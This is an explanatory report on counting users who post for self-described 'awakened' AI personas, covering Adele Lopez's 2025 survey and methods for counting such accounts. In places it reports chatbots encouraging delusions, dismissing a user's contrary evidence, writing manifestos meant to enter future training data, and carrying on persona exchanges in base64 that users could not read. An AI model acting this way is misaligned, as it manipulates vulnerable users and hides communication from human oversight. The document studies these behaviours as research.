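# Counting the Users Who Spread AI Personas in Online Communities

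## The personas, the communities and what a count can show

Since early 2025, some users of AI chatbots have posted online on behalf of characters that their chatbots play. The characters have names, claim to have awakened or become conscious, and repeatedly use a few images, such as spirals, recursion and a flame. Users post the characters' writings on Reddit, Discord and personal websites, and some share short texts meant to produce a similar character in other people's chatbots. Adele Lopez, a software engineer who searched Reddit for accounts that post this material, named the characters Spiral personas in her 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*.

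The number of users who spread AI personas is unknown. The press has treated these users as a movement, with headlines such as Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* and The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. Gizmodo reports that Lopez rejected the label "cult" because the AI systems do not act in concert and the users organise themselves. There is no membership to count, only scattered posts, and Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) write in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that attempts to quantify the apparent spike of spring 2025 "are not yet available".

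### How a chatbot keeps up a character

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program first trained to predict how a piece of text continues. Much of the training text consists of people talking, arguing or telling stories, so a model that predicts well has to imitate many kinds of speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls each of these simulated characters a persona, including real humans, fictional characters, and real and invented AI systems. Further training then refines one persona, the helpful Assistant that users talk to in ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, compares such characters to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss although he does not exist, and adds that the character is distinct from the AI system. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory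 is, but counting the users who spread personas relies only on its more modest claim that one model can voice many characters.

For counting, an AI persona is defined more narrowly as a named character with a stable manner and self-description that a chatbot keeps up across one or more conversations. The model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so a character that has lasted twenty exchanges will probably last through the next.

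Some users ask for a character outright, but a model can also drift from its usual one without being asked. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used GPT-5 to play the user in conversations with another model, Qwen 3 32B, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. It measured from Qwen's internal activity how far the model moved from its usual Assistant character. Qwen stayed close to that character in conversations about coding or writing. It moved furthest away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, though nobody was trying to trick it out of its role. Most of the users counted here seem to have used a ChatGPT model rather than Qwen, and a model can move away from the Assistant character without becoming a named being that talks about spirals. Still, the result makes it plausible that some users met a persona without seeking one.

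ChatGPT's memory features let a persona last beyond a single chat, which gives its user more to introduce to other people. The older feature, saved memories, keeps short notes, mostly of things the user has told ChatGPT to remember. The newer one, which OpenAI added in April 2025, draws on the user's past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through the chat history and writes up what may be useful later, without waiting for a request. This process could easily carry forward a persona's name, its way of speaking and the story of its awakening.

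It would do so imperfectly. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) says free users got a lighter version of memory with only short-term continuity. That page also says deleting a chat does not erase the memories saved from it, so notes about a persona can outlast the conversation in which it began.

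### What the users post

Lopez's essay describes a composite user through the spring and summer of 2025, and warns that the stages vary in length and order. The user has an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes a long-dormant one. After a period of heavy conversation with ChatGPT, the user returns to Reddit and posts an introduction, which opens with a preamble in the user's own words and continues with a long statement in the persona's voice about its existence and awakening. The user typically posts the same introduction to several AI-sentience forums. The communities call the pair of user and persona a dyad. Dyads often sign their posts jointly with a row of symbols and a title; Lopez found "Flamebearer", and Rolling Stone lists "Flamekeeper" and "Mirrorwalker". The user stops posting about earlier interests, and the chatbot soon writes most of the comments. Some users eventually stopped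 adding or signing anything themselves.

Much of what dyads post is text for other people to use. A seed is a short prompt that users share to call up such a persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced the expected sort of persona. A spore is a saved file or text that defines a particular persona, so that its user can restore it or move it to another company's model. Users mostly make spores for themselves, though some publish them widely, whereas seeds are meant for strangers to use. An account that posts seeds is therefore trying to spread personas, while an account asking for help with its spore may not be.

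The manifestos are longer treatises on consciousness, recursion and enlightenment, often with a disclaimer from the human about knowing little of the subject. Many are openly intended to get into the training data of future models. Other dyads campaign for AI rights, and Lopez found their demands fairly consistent.

Users also stage conversations between personas by relaying the messages themselves. One user posts a message from a persona, a second pastes it into their own chatbot and posts the reply, and the first then does the same with that reply. Lopez suspects that the elaborate greetings and sign-offs are partly there to show users which part to copy. One exchange she found switched to base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable strings of characters, and she presumes that the two users no longer knew what they were relaying. Two people may produce a thread of forty such comments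 without writing any of the text themselves.

### Where they post it

Reddit consists of many forums called subreddits, each devoted to a topic, where users submit posts and comment on them. Paid administrators run the site, but volunteer moderators run each subreddit and can remove posts and ban users. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) describes moderators' latitude to set their subreddit's rules as enormous. Lopez reports that moderators of forums meant for human conversation quickly shut down persona posts, which often led the users who posted them to found their own subreddits. The welcome post of one spiral-themed subreddit, r/EchoSpiral, addresses people for whom the chatbot has stopped behaving like a tool and "starts behaving like a mirror". Digital Trends explains that a subreddit's founder can also make it private, which closes its contents to outsiders.

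The size of a subreddit is a poor guide to how many people post personas there. Users can usually post without being members, according to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today. In September 2025, Reddit replaced the public member count with two other figures (Tubefilter, 2025). The first is the number of unique visitors over seven days, based on a rolling 28-day average, which includes people who only read. The second is the number of posts and comments that week, excluding any that are no longer up, so it misses persona posts that moderators have removed.

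Discord communities are harder to observe from outside. Each one is a server with text and voice channels, a member list and its own moderators, and people normally join through an invitation link. *Teen Vigilance* (Koung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Reddit, where outsiders can read public discussions without joining. Anyone can preview the open channels of servers listed in Discovery, Discord's public directory, but restricted channels stay hidden. According to *A Party That Never Stops* (2025), a server must reach a minimum size, age and level of activity to be listed. *Discord Unveiled* (2025) found 31,673 listed servers in November 2024, but any user can create a server, and a private group of a dozen dyads would not be listed. Someone who does join can read the member list, but it doesn't show which members have a persona.

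Lopez also found dyads with personal websites and found some of the more ambitious projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A personal website may have no member list, and its readers leave no public trace.

### Four things to count

One user might write an introduction for a persona and post it to twelve subreddits, six times from an old account and six times from a new one. A search would find twelve posts from two accounts, though only one person posted them. The number of people the persona affected would be unknown. Perhaps it affected only the user, or perhaps also a reader who copied a seed from the post and never wrote about it. Reports about these communities easily confuse the number of posts, the number of accounts, the number of people posting and the number of people affected.

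A count of posts measures the volume of text, which is what moderators care about and also matters to AI developers, because public text becomes training data. Pollak and colleagues describe a loop in which users and chatbots develop a framework in private, communities circulate the parts that resonate, and the most widely shared parts are the most likely to reach future models. For predicting what reaches those models, it hardly matters whether ten thousand posts came from fifty people or five thousand. But post counts are nearly useless for measuring how many people are involved, because a chatbot can write as many posts as its user is willing to paste.

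An account is the smallest unit that an outsider can follow over time. Its history shows when persona posts begin, whether they displace earlier interests and whether they stop. Accounts are therefore the natural unit to collect, and counting them shows how many separate public identities have spread a persona on a given site.

Most readers who ask how big the phenomenon is want to know how many people post. Counting accounts overstates that number when one person runs several. Reddit users commonly open temporary "throwaway" accounts for a single purpose, and *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) finds that content from such accounts is more likely to break rules and to be removed. A user whose persona posts keep being removed has a reason to open another account. The same person may also have a Discord account and a website, with nothing to show that they belong to one person.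 A count can also be too low, because it misses people who post only on private servers or whose posts disappeared before anyone collected them.

The people affected include everyone who has had such a persona in a private chat and said nothing about it in public, as well as readers whose beliefs changed but who never posted. Neither group can be counted directly from public posts. Estimating their size from the number of posters requires an assumption about what share of affected users ever post, and that share is unknown. Chatbot companies could make a better estimate because they hold the conversations.

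The number of accounts could rise either because personas spread from user to user or because they arise separately in many conversations. If they spread by contact, new cases should depend on how many people come across seeds and the forums that share them, and closing a large subreddit might slow the growth. If they arise separately, new cases should depend on how many people hold long, searching conversations with a particular model, and the forums are only where those people show up afterwards. Distinguishing between these causes requires details of individual cases, such as whether a user pasted in a seed before the persona appeared.

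Lopez's essay has evidence for both spread and separate origin. In the few full transcripts she found, the user had often started from a seed. But she thinks the main themes arose independently in most instances, because users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts, and concluded that someone had stolen them. This evidence is suggestive but weak, since people forget where they first saw a phrase. There is stronger evidence that separate origin is possible in principle. Language models left to talk to each other tend to drift into recurring themes, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift from the assigned persona within eight rounds of a model talking to itself. Pollak and colleagues note that for some models the themes are spiritual ones close to those in the spiral communities.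 Themes that arise separately in this way still have a common cause, since two users who have never met may have been talking to the same model.

### Psychosis and companionship

News reports often mention these communities alongside "AI psychosis", cases in which a chatbot has encouraged or elaborated a user's delusions. The subject matter overlaps. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversation logs, and belief in the chatbot's sentience recurs across its cases, sometimes with rituals or home-made physics. In one case, the user presented articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. But those users came to attention through their private conversations, and a user can have such delusions without posting publicly. Conversely, Lopez considers psychosis the exception among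 the accounts she read and describes many cases as rather benign.

Writers disagree about how the two are related. Lopez calls them related yet distinct, and suspects that ChatGPT's expanded memory contributed to both. Pollak and colleagues, two of whom work in psychiatry, see the clinical cases as the visible extreme of a continuous distribution across the wider population. If they are right, a count of posters might be a very rough guide to the milder part of that distribution, but it would not be a count of patients on either view. Diagnostic manuals define a delusion partly as a belief that others in the person's culture don't share, and Pollak and colleagues cite polling in which around 10% of adults already thought AI was conscious. A post declaring that a chatbot is awake is therefore poor evidence of illness, and a researcher reading Reddit has little other evidence to use.

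Romantic companionship is easier to confuse with persona posting, because a chatbot boyfriend is an AI persona too. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a Reddit community of people with AI partners and finds a subculture with its own norms and defences against outside criticism. Community support and bonding made up 11.62% of its discussions. Members may post about their companions for years without claiming that anything awakened or trying to call up the same character in a stranger's chatbot. Lopez was surprised to find that previously using AI for sexual or romantic roleplay did not seem to predict who ended up with a Spiral persona, but she observed that the relationship often turned romantic once a dyad had formed. Counting everyone with an AI partner would therefore include a large and mostly separate population, while excluding every romantic dyad would miss many relevant accounts.

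## Adele Lopez's 2025 survey and the estimates drawn from it

News sites put the spread of Spiral personas at about 10,000 cases, a figure that goes back to one person, Adele Lopez, reading Reddit by hand. She published *The Rise of Parasitic AI* in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality. The essay contains no total, but she gave her case count and estimates in the comments when readers asked for them.

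### How Lopez searched

Lopez went through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other websites. She did this without AI help to rule out sabotage or corruption by an AI, in case things were far worse than she expected. Reading an account's history by hand often makes it possible to tell a believer from a person making fun of believers, which a keyword search usually can't do. But it is slow. The essay and some planned follow-ups took almost a month of her working time. When she answered the comments, she had recorded 115 cases, all of them on Reddit, including users with no apparent delusions. She had come across many more that she hadn't got around to recording, and she called herself "not very good or organized" at collecting this kind of data.

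Lopez linked to a directory of persona subreddits and said she had looked through about half of them, as well as some that weren't listed. She described many as tiny, with around ten subscribers, almost no upvotes, and the founder as the only regular poster. The users rarely posted about anyone else's AI. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) similarly reports that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. A forum with one active member is easy to leave out of a directory and hard to come across by chance, so Lopez may have found most of the busy subreddits and still missed a large share of the human-AI dyads.

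### What she reported about the accounts

One reader took the long-dormant accounts in Lopez's essay as a sign that the personas cause people who seldom post to start posting constantly. Lopez answered that "maybe 30%-ish" of the accounts were newly created, and that she couldn't tell whether their owners had used other accounts before.

If that share holds for the 115 recorded cases, about 35 had no earlier history. Her observation that persona posts replace a user's previous interests can then come only from the other 80 or so. That observation is her best evidence that something changed in these users' lives, rather than that they found a new hobby and opened an account for it. She doesn't report how many of the older accounts showed the change, or how complete it was.

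Lopez also listed what seemed to her the strongest predictors of who ends up with a Spiral persona:

- use of psychedelics or heavy use of cannabis
- mental illness, neurodivergence or a traumatic brain injury
- an interest in mysticism, pseudoscience or spirituality

Beyond these, she thought the phenomenon had reached people from all walks of life, and mentioned grandmothers, teenage boys, homeless addicts and successful software developers.

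The list has no percentages and no comparison group. If a fifth of the persona accounts had posted about psychedelics, for example, that would mean little until someone checked the share among other Reddit users who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day, which might also be a fifth.

Lopez also partly selected for mysticism. She looked in forums about AI sentience and recognised the personas by their spirals, flames and symbols, including the triangular alchemical signs for the elements, which she calls "a good tell". She would have been less likely to notice a user whose chatbot claimed to be awake but wrote plainly, so some of the link between mysticism and Spiral personas must come from the way she searched.

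Drug use and illness are less closely tied to how Lopez searched, but she could see them only where users had written about them. Her list is a reasonable set of hypotheses. Testing them would require a second group of accounts of similar age, whose owners were equally absorbed in ChatGPT but never posted on behalf of a persona.

### From 115 cases to an estimate

Lopez gave at least three versions of her estimate in the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. When a reader asked how many people were affected, she guessed "in the thousands to ten-thousands". Another reader asked whether she had found tens of thousands of cases. She said that was more or less right, but that tens of thousands was her high estimate and something like 2,000 her low one. She gave a third reader a range of about 2,000 to 10,000 cases and said she was "not at all confident" of it. The top of her range thus moved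 from tens of thousands to 10,000 within one discussion, as one would expect of an informed guess.

She didn't explain how she got from 115 to thousands. Doubling the 115 to allow for the unsearched half of the directory gives 230. A total of 2,000 is nearly nine times that, and 10,000 is more than forty times. The rest would have to come from cases she saw but didn't record, subreddits missing from the directory, and X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn, where she believed there were similar communities. She didn't estimate how many came from any of these. Her guess deserves some weight, since she had read far more accounts than she recorded and may have had a good sense of how many were left. But nobody else can check that sense or tell which of these sources contributes most.

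It is also unclear whether Lopez was estimating everyone affected or only those who post about it. The reader had asked about people affected, and Lopez mentioned in her answer that a sizeable number of cases probably involve people who don't post about it. If her range includes them, fewer people spread personas in public than the range suggests. Otherwise, the number affected is higher than her range, and another commenter thought it might plausibly exceed a million.

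A reader pointed out that Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, had put AI psychosis at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 users. Lopez calculated that, with around 800 million ChatGPT users, the lower rate would give 8,000 cases, which falls within her range of 2,000 to 10,000. The higher rate would give 80,000, far above it. The comparison doesn't lend her estimate much support, because the two agree only at the lower rate and, as she warned, her estimate was not about psychosis.

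### How 10,000 became a count

Several news sites repeated the number in August 2026, when they followed up Hayden Field's Verge article on spiralism. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports it most carefully. According to TechRepublic, Lopez estimated roughly 10,000 cases at some point during 2025 across Reddit, Discord, X, LinkedIn and Substack, and the figure is uncertain.

Other writers dropped the uncertainty. On the same day, Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, on the French site Clubic, that Lopez "a recensé environ 10 000 cas", meaning that she counted or listed about 10,000 cases. Three days later, Punto Informatico's *Il caso dello spiralismo, la religione creata dall'AI*, which cites Field's article as its source, described about 10,000 cases as "osservati" (observed).

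The 10,000 figure is an estimate. It matches the top of the narrower range Lopez gave in September 2025, when she had recorded 115 cases. At her rate of 115 cases a month, recording 10,000 by the same methods would have taken about seven years. She could have worked faster, since she also spent that month writing, but not fast enough to reach 10,000 by the end of 2025.

Lopez may well have revised the estimate since. In the comments she had named X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn as other places with similar communities, whereas the 2026 articles leave out Facebook and add Substack. This suggests that the later figure comes from something she told The Verge rather than from her old comment. Perhaps she had come to favour the upper end of her range. Even so, a single figure of 10,000 sounds firmer than a range of 2,000 to 10,000 in which she had no confidence.

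The articles also leave it unclear whether the 10,000 were all active at the same time. TechRepublic describes the phenomenon as reaching that size at one point in the year, which suggests a peak, while "recorded in 2025" suggests a running total of everyone who had ever started. The two can differ a lot when people stop posting after a few months. In September 2025, Lopez's impression was that the number of cases was still rising, though more slowly than before August, but she also described the whole phenomenon as cooling off. Both could be true if new users were still arriving while many earlier ones lost interest. According to Loupia's headline, spiralism was winning more and more followers in August 2026, but TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reports that posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o that February.

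Some writers have also changed the unit from accounts to conversations. Brinsa, who credits The Verge, writes that Lopez found the pattern across thousands of conversations between humans and chatbots, and TechRepublic's article opens in much the same way. Lopez mostly read public posts. She found few transcripts, and only one seemed to cover the whole story. The thousands in her essay are possible accounts, presumably including many she looked at and rejected.

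### The figures from CivAI

CivAI, a nonprofit that publishes on the risks of AI, released *Parasitic AI* in March 2026. Lopez wrote it as an update to her survey, using the accounts she had been tracking. TechRepublic also reports its finding that about 30% of the personas tracked went on to organise some kind of project, but it describes CivAI as having "documented a similar pattern", which makes the update look like a second group's confirmation of Lopez's work.

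The 30% figure is still useful for checking an impression from Lopez's 2025 essay, where she called the project stage "a very consistent development" and described it as the next step in a typical user's story. Her figure in the CivAI article is that about 30% of cases reach this stage, which she considers a high rate given how much effort a project takes. If she meant the same thing by "project" both times, most users never reached a stage that her essay had presented as typical.

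The definition may have changed, however. The essay lists seeds and spores among the projects, along with subreddits, manifestos and campaigns for AI rights. The CivAI article introduces its types of project with the phrase "in addition to spreading seeds", so it is unclear whether a user who only shared seeds counts. The same caution applies to the essay's other claims about frequency, such as Lopez's remark that it is "fairly common" for users to move a persona to another company's model. She may be right about those too, but she gives no numbers for them.

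CivAI's article doesn't give the number of cases behind the 30% figure. If it was the original 115, about 35 users started a project. A random sample of 115 would have a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, but this sample wasn't random. People who start subreddits and publish manifestos are much easier to notice than people who post one introduction and go quiet, so the true share among all persona posters is probably below 30%.

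Her other new figure is the share of users who kept posting. According to CivAI, about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting spiral material since August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. In August 2026 TechRepublic reported her as saying that about half of the accounts she originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. Either very few of the remaining users stopped in the five months between the two articles, or the second statement repeats the first. If the second figure was up to date, it is rather striking, because it would mean that half the users were still posting about a year after she recorded them, even though the model most of them had started on was gone.

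### The survey as a census

Lopez wanted to know what the personas were getting people to do, not to take a census, so it made sense to follow the most striking cases. A census would have required deciding in advance where to look. The directory could have served as a sampling frame, a list of communities from which to draw cases, but she hasn't published which half of it she searched or how she chose the subreddits that weren't on it. Without this information, nobody can scale her count of 115 up to the whole of Reddit, or repeat the search a year later and compare the results.

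She also published no rule for what counts as a case. Typical examples of the pattern in her essay are easy to recognise, but its boundaries are vague. Some personas oppose spiralism, for example, and others claim complete sovereignty, which she attributes to their users' own agendas. She also mentions a man who seems to have used only the Chinese model DeepSeek. His case had more to do with changes in his offline life, and she calls it "very non-central". It isn't clear whether any of these cases are among the 115.

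The usual way to find out how far a result depends on one reader's judgement is to have a second person classify the same accounts independently, and nobody did this. Lopez changed at least one judgement after a reader objected that she had no support for calling most cases clearly parasitic, by which she means harmful to the user. She replied that this was her own assessment, agreed that she might have overstated it, and edited the essay. Nobody has measured how often a second reader would agree with her, but agreement would probably be higher on the count than on the harm, because harm is harder to judge from posts than whether an account speaks for a persona.

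Several readers asked for the data. One wanted a table with dates, anonymous user IDs, subreddits and the features of each case, and without evidence that others could verify, thought the trend was unlikely to be widespread. Another proposed a dataset that researchers would share privately, to keep it out of the training data of future models. Lopez has a good reason not to publish names, since she didn't want to draw hostile attention to people who may be unwell. An anonymised table would avoid much of this risk, but it couldn't include quotations, because anyone could find a quotation's author with a search engine.

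Even so, Lopez's 115 cases establish a minimum count. If a stricter reader rejected a third of them, more than 75 Reddit accounts would remain that had posted on behalf of such personas by September 2025, all found in an incomplete search of one site. A few might belong to the same person, but there are still far too many to be one group of friends or a single hoaxer with spare accounts. Showing this didn't require a random sample. Her descriptions have also held up well. Pollak, writing in *Spiralware* about a year after the first reports, still considers her essay the definitive early account.

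The survey describes a population that has since changed. Pollak describes a growing market in paid apps built around AI guides and "higher selves", some of which sell access to a persona by subscription. The streaming service Gaia claims that its members sent its AI guides over two million prompts in the first sixty days of testing. That number isn't comparable to Lopez's 10,000, because it counts messages to a commercial product, and most of the people who sent them may never have posted about a persona anywhere. But some of them will have, and a researcher who returned to the subreddits of 2025 might miss them.

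## Deciding which accounts count as spreading a persona

A repeatable count needs a rule for deciding which accounts are spreading an AI persona, written down before anyone starts reading. Lopez published no such rule. A Reddit user who posts a persona's manifestos every day for three months is clearly spreading it. A user who asks whether anyone else's ChatGPT has given itself a name has also mentioned a persona, but isn't clearly spreading one.

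### Four grades of involvement

The rule should rest on what accounts do, since posts are better evidence of actions than of beliefs. Four grades cover most of what Lopez described:

| Grade | What the account has done |
|---|---|
| Mention | Described a persona without posting its words |
| Single posting | Posted at least one passage as the persona's own words |
| Repeated posting | Posted on behalf of the same persona on three or more days |
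| Recruitment | Offered strangers a seed or spore, or urged them to awaken a persona |

An account should also count only if its persona claims to have awakened or become conscious, which excludes most accounts that post only about a chatbot partner. A persona that opposes spiralism counts if it makes that claim, and the researcher can record separately whether it uses spiral imagery.

An account gets the highest grade that any of its posts reaches, so someone who posts one seed and disappears is a recruiter. A hoaxer who passes off a seed as genuine is also a recruiter, because strangers can use it either way. The three-day threshold is arbitrary. Two or five days would be just as defensible, and a careful count would also give the totals for those.

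Nobody has published a count of persona accounts by grade, but a study of companion forums suggests how much such a count could depend on the definition. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to label 5,504 Reddit posts from eight AI companion communities. The search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment, yet only 45% of the posts, or about 2,480, concerned the user's own relationship with a bot. Only 970 were focused on relationships.

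The number of persona accounts probably falls about as sharply towards the top of the scale. About 30% of the cases in CivAI's article led to a project, and some projects don't involve recruiting anyone. Repeated posting and recruitment together come closest to the ordinary meaning of "spreading a persona", since people often paste a single strange reply out of curiosity. A headline figure should count the accounts in those two grades, with the counts for the other two published beside it.

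### Markers and what else they catch

Nobody can read every account on Reddit, so a search has to start from features that a computer can find. The easiest to find are the alchemical symbols, which have their own block of character codes. The triangles that Lopez called a good tell are rare in ordinary posts, but people who write about alchemy, the occult or the personas themselves also use them. For example, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reproduces almost the whole block in a table, so a symbol search would flag it.

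The recurring vocabulary is harder to search for. A commenter under the essay, who described coming out of a months-long episode with a persona, listed the words that chatbots use in this state, including "spiral", "field", "lattice", "coherence", "resonance", "recursion" and "glyphs". Programmers write about recursion every day, physicists write about fields and resonance, and anxious people say that they are spiralling. Requiring several of the words in one post excludes most of these posts, but not the commenter's warning, which contains all of the words. Former users, critics and journalists quote the vocabulary at length, and to exclude them someone has to work out who is speaking and whether the account endorses the words.

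Fiction can contain all of the markers at once. Commenters under Lopez's essay traced some of the personas' imagery to the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction site. One reader proposed a short story about three users whose chatbots coordinate in secret code, and another reported having written it. An extract from such a story could contain a named persona, a manifesto and a row of symbols. The forum and the rest of the account's history usually show that it is fiction. Role-play is harder to classify, because a user may begin by playing along and later come to believe in the persona. A workable rule is to exclude posts in forums where everyone is understood to be in character, but to include the account if it posts the same material elsewhere without saying it is role-play.

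Joint signatures are more specific, because few other users sign posts together with a chatbot. People with AI partners sometimes do, but the condition about awakening excludes most of them. A search for signatures also misses some of the most involved accounts, because some users eventually stop signing their posts.

The remaining evidence is writing style. Lopez recognised many comments as the work of a chatbot, and software can attempt the same judgement on a larger scale. In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector called Fast-DetectGPT on posts and comments made in 51 popular subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The detector uses a small language model to calculate how probable a text is, then compares that probability with those of slightly altered versions. Machine-written text tends to show a characteristic gap between them.

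To limit false alarms, La Cava and colleagues required a detector score of at least 0.99 and considered only texts of 250 tokens or more (roughly 190 words). That left fewer than a quarter of the 38 million comments they had collected. A detector used this cautiously would be suitable for manifestos but would skip most replies and sign-offs. There is also no reason to expect it to work on messages written in symbols or base64.

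Even a perfect detector of machine-written text couldn't tell a persona's posts from other chatbot output. People also use chatbots to tidy their grammar, translate or answer a question quickly, and the resulting text may look just as machine-written as a persona's. In La Cava and colleagues' results, the highest monthly share of machine-written comments was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023, about two years before the spiral communities appeared. Detectors are more useful for following an account already under suspicion. If its long posts change from human to machine writing in the same month as a persona's name appears, that supports Lopez's description of users handing over their writing to the chatbot.

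### From keyword search to human review

Because each marker also brings in many irrelevant posts, researchers usually search in stages. A keyword search reduces millions of posts to a manageable number, a language model labels those, and people check a sample of the labels. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) followed this procedure in *Like a Therapist, But Not* to find Reddit posts about using AI for emotional support. They started with 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health subreddits and had about 3.5 million left after removing deleted, duplicate and very short ones.

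To choose their keywords, they had a language model, GPT-4o mini, pick out the relevant posts from 120,000 chosen at random, and they took about 800 AI-related terms from those. After removing duplicates and reviewing the rest by hand, they had 146 keywords. A search for personas would benefit from the same step. Keywords taken from Lopez's essay would turn up the mystical personas she had noticed, but a random sample might also supply keywords for personas that write plainly.

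The 146 keywords matched 572,734 posts. GPT-4o mini then classified 6,206 of these as describing the use of AI for support, so about 99% of the keyword matches were irrelevant. Further labelling removed advertisements and other unsuitable posts, leaving 5,126. The published dataset, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support on Reddit* (2026), contains post identifiers and labels but no text. Persona researchers could publish their data in the same form.

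The human check in this study is better at catching wrong inclusions than omissions. Two authors reviewed 100 posts the model had labelled relevant and 100 it had rejected, and refined the instructions until its labels agreed well with their own. But the model eventually rejected more than 566,000 posts. Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes in their sample of 100 rejections, up to about 3% of all rejections, or some 17,000 posts, could still have been wrong, which is more than three times the size of the final dataset. Missing that many posts would be a serious problem for a count, though it matters little for a study of what people say about AI therapy.

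In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) show how to account for cases that a search misses. They searched 5,018,079 Texas police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The same model also read 499,306 unflagged reports to estimate how many the screen had missed. After correcting for reports wrongly included and reports missed, they estimated 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The interval for a count of persona accounts would probably be wider, because an officer usually states a pregnancy outright, whereas a reader often has to infer from several posts that a user speaks for a persona.

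Rafe and Das are also careful to call these pregnancies "documented". In every year, the reports recorded at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers expected from birth statistics. A count of persona accounts likewise includes only documented cases.

A search for personas also needs to classify accounts rather than single posts. The model can label posts first, and then a person can read the history of each account with a flagged post and assign a grade. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* offers a labelling method to follow. The paper describes each of 28 behaviours, among them a chatbot presenting itself as sentient, with up to 12 examples that fit and up to 12 that don't. A language model read each message with the three before it and scored how well it matched the description from 0 to 10. A score of seven was enough for most behaviours, but the most serious ones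 required nine, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Recruitment would be a good candidate for the stricter cut-off, since it is the most serious label an account can receive.

The choice of model also needs testing. Aghakhani and Rezapour compared five models on 100 posts that they had labelled by hand, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the true examples and raises few false alarms. The scores for judging whether the user felt an emotional bond with the AI ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. No model was best at everything, and Aghakhani and Rezapour used two for different questions.

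### Agreement between coders

Human review is reliable only to the extent that reviewers agree on which accounts are cases. The percentage of accounts on which two reviewers give the same answer is a misleading measure of agreement when cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 accounts and each mark 20 as cases, but only 10 accounts appear on both lists. They agree on 98% of the accounts, nearly all of them obvious non-cases, yet each reviewer rejected half of the accounts the other marked.

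Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two coders had each marked 20 of the 1,000 accounts at random, they would be expected to agree on 96.08% of them. They actually agreed on 98%, so their kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

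The closest real example is *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of clinicians read 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbot use. They rated each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters agreed on whether the person had delusions in 70.8% of reports, with a kappa of 0.52. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 39%. They agreed on harm to others in 93.5% of reports, but kappa was only 0.27 because few reports described such harm, so chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement.

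Clinicians agreed only moderately about delusions in reports written to describe harm, and a researcher reading Reddit posts should expect no better. This is another reason to base the case definition on actions. Morrin and colleagues' raters agreed more about belief in AI consciousness (kappa 0.64) than about technospiritual or mystical themes (kappa 0.46), which supports asking whether the persona claims to be conscious instead of whether it sounds mystical. Their category "possibly mentioned" is also worth copying, because it lets a researcher publish a low total without the doubtful accounts and a high total with them.

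Kappa can be low for rare features even when coders seldom disagree, so Aghakhani and Rezapour also reported Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rarity. Across their 13 more detailed labels, kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 and AC1 from 0.64 to 0.94. High agreement on either measure doesn't mean the coders are right, because they could both mistake a role-player for a believer.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

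Suppose a researcher has collected 50,000 accounts from forums about AI, and a classifier flags 1,500 of them, or 3%, as spreading a persona. Tests on hand-labelled accounts show that its sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of true cases, and that its specificity is 98%, meaning that it correctly passes over 98% of the other accounts. The flags come from two sources:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

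Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction in epidemiology that *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the true share is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 1.28%, which is about 641 accounts. The classifier flags about 513 of them and misses 128. The other 987 flags are false, so about two in three flagged accounts have not spread a persona. There are this many false flags, even with a specificity of 98%, because the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the roughly 49,000 accounts that have not spread one.

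The result depends heavily on the exact specificity. The same 1,500 flags give very different totals:

| Specificity | Estimated true cases | True cases among the 1,500 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 641 | 513 |
| 99% | 1,266 | 1,013 |
| 99.5% | 1,572 | 1,258 |

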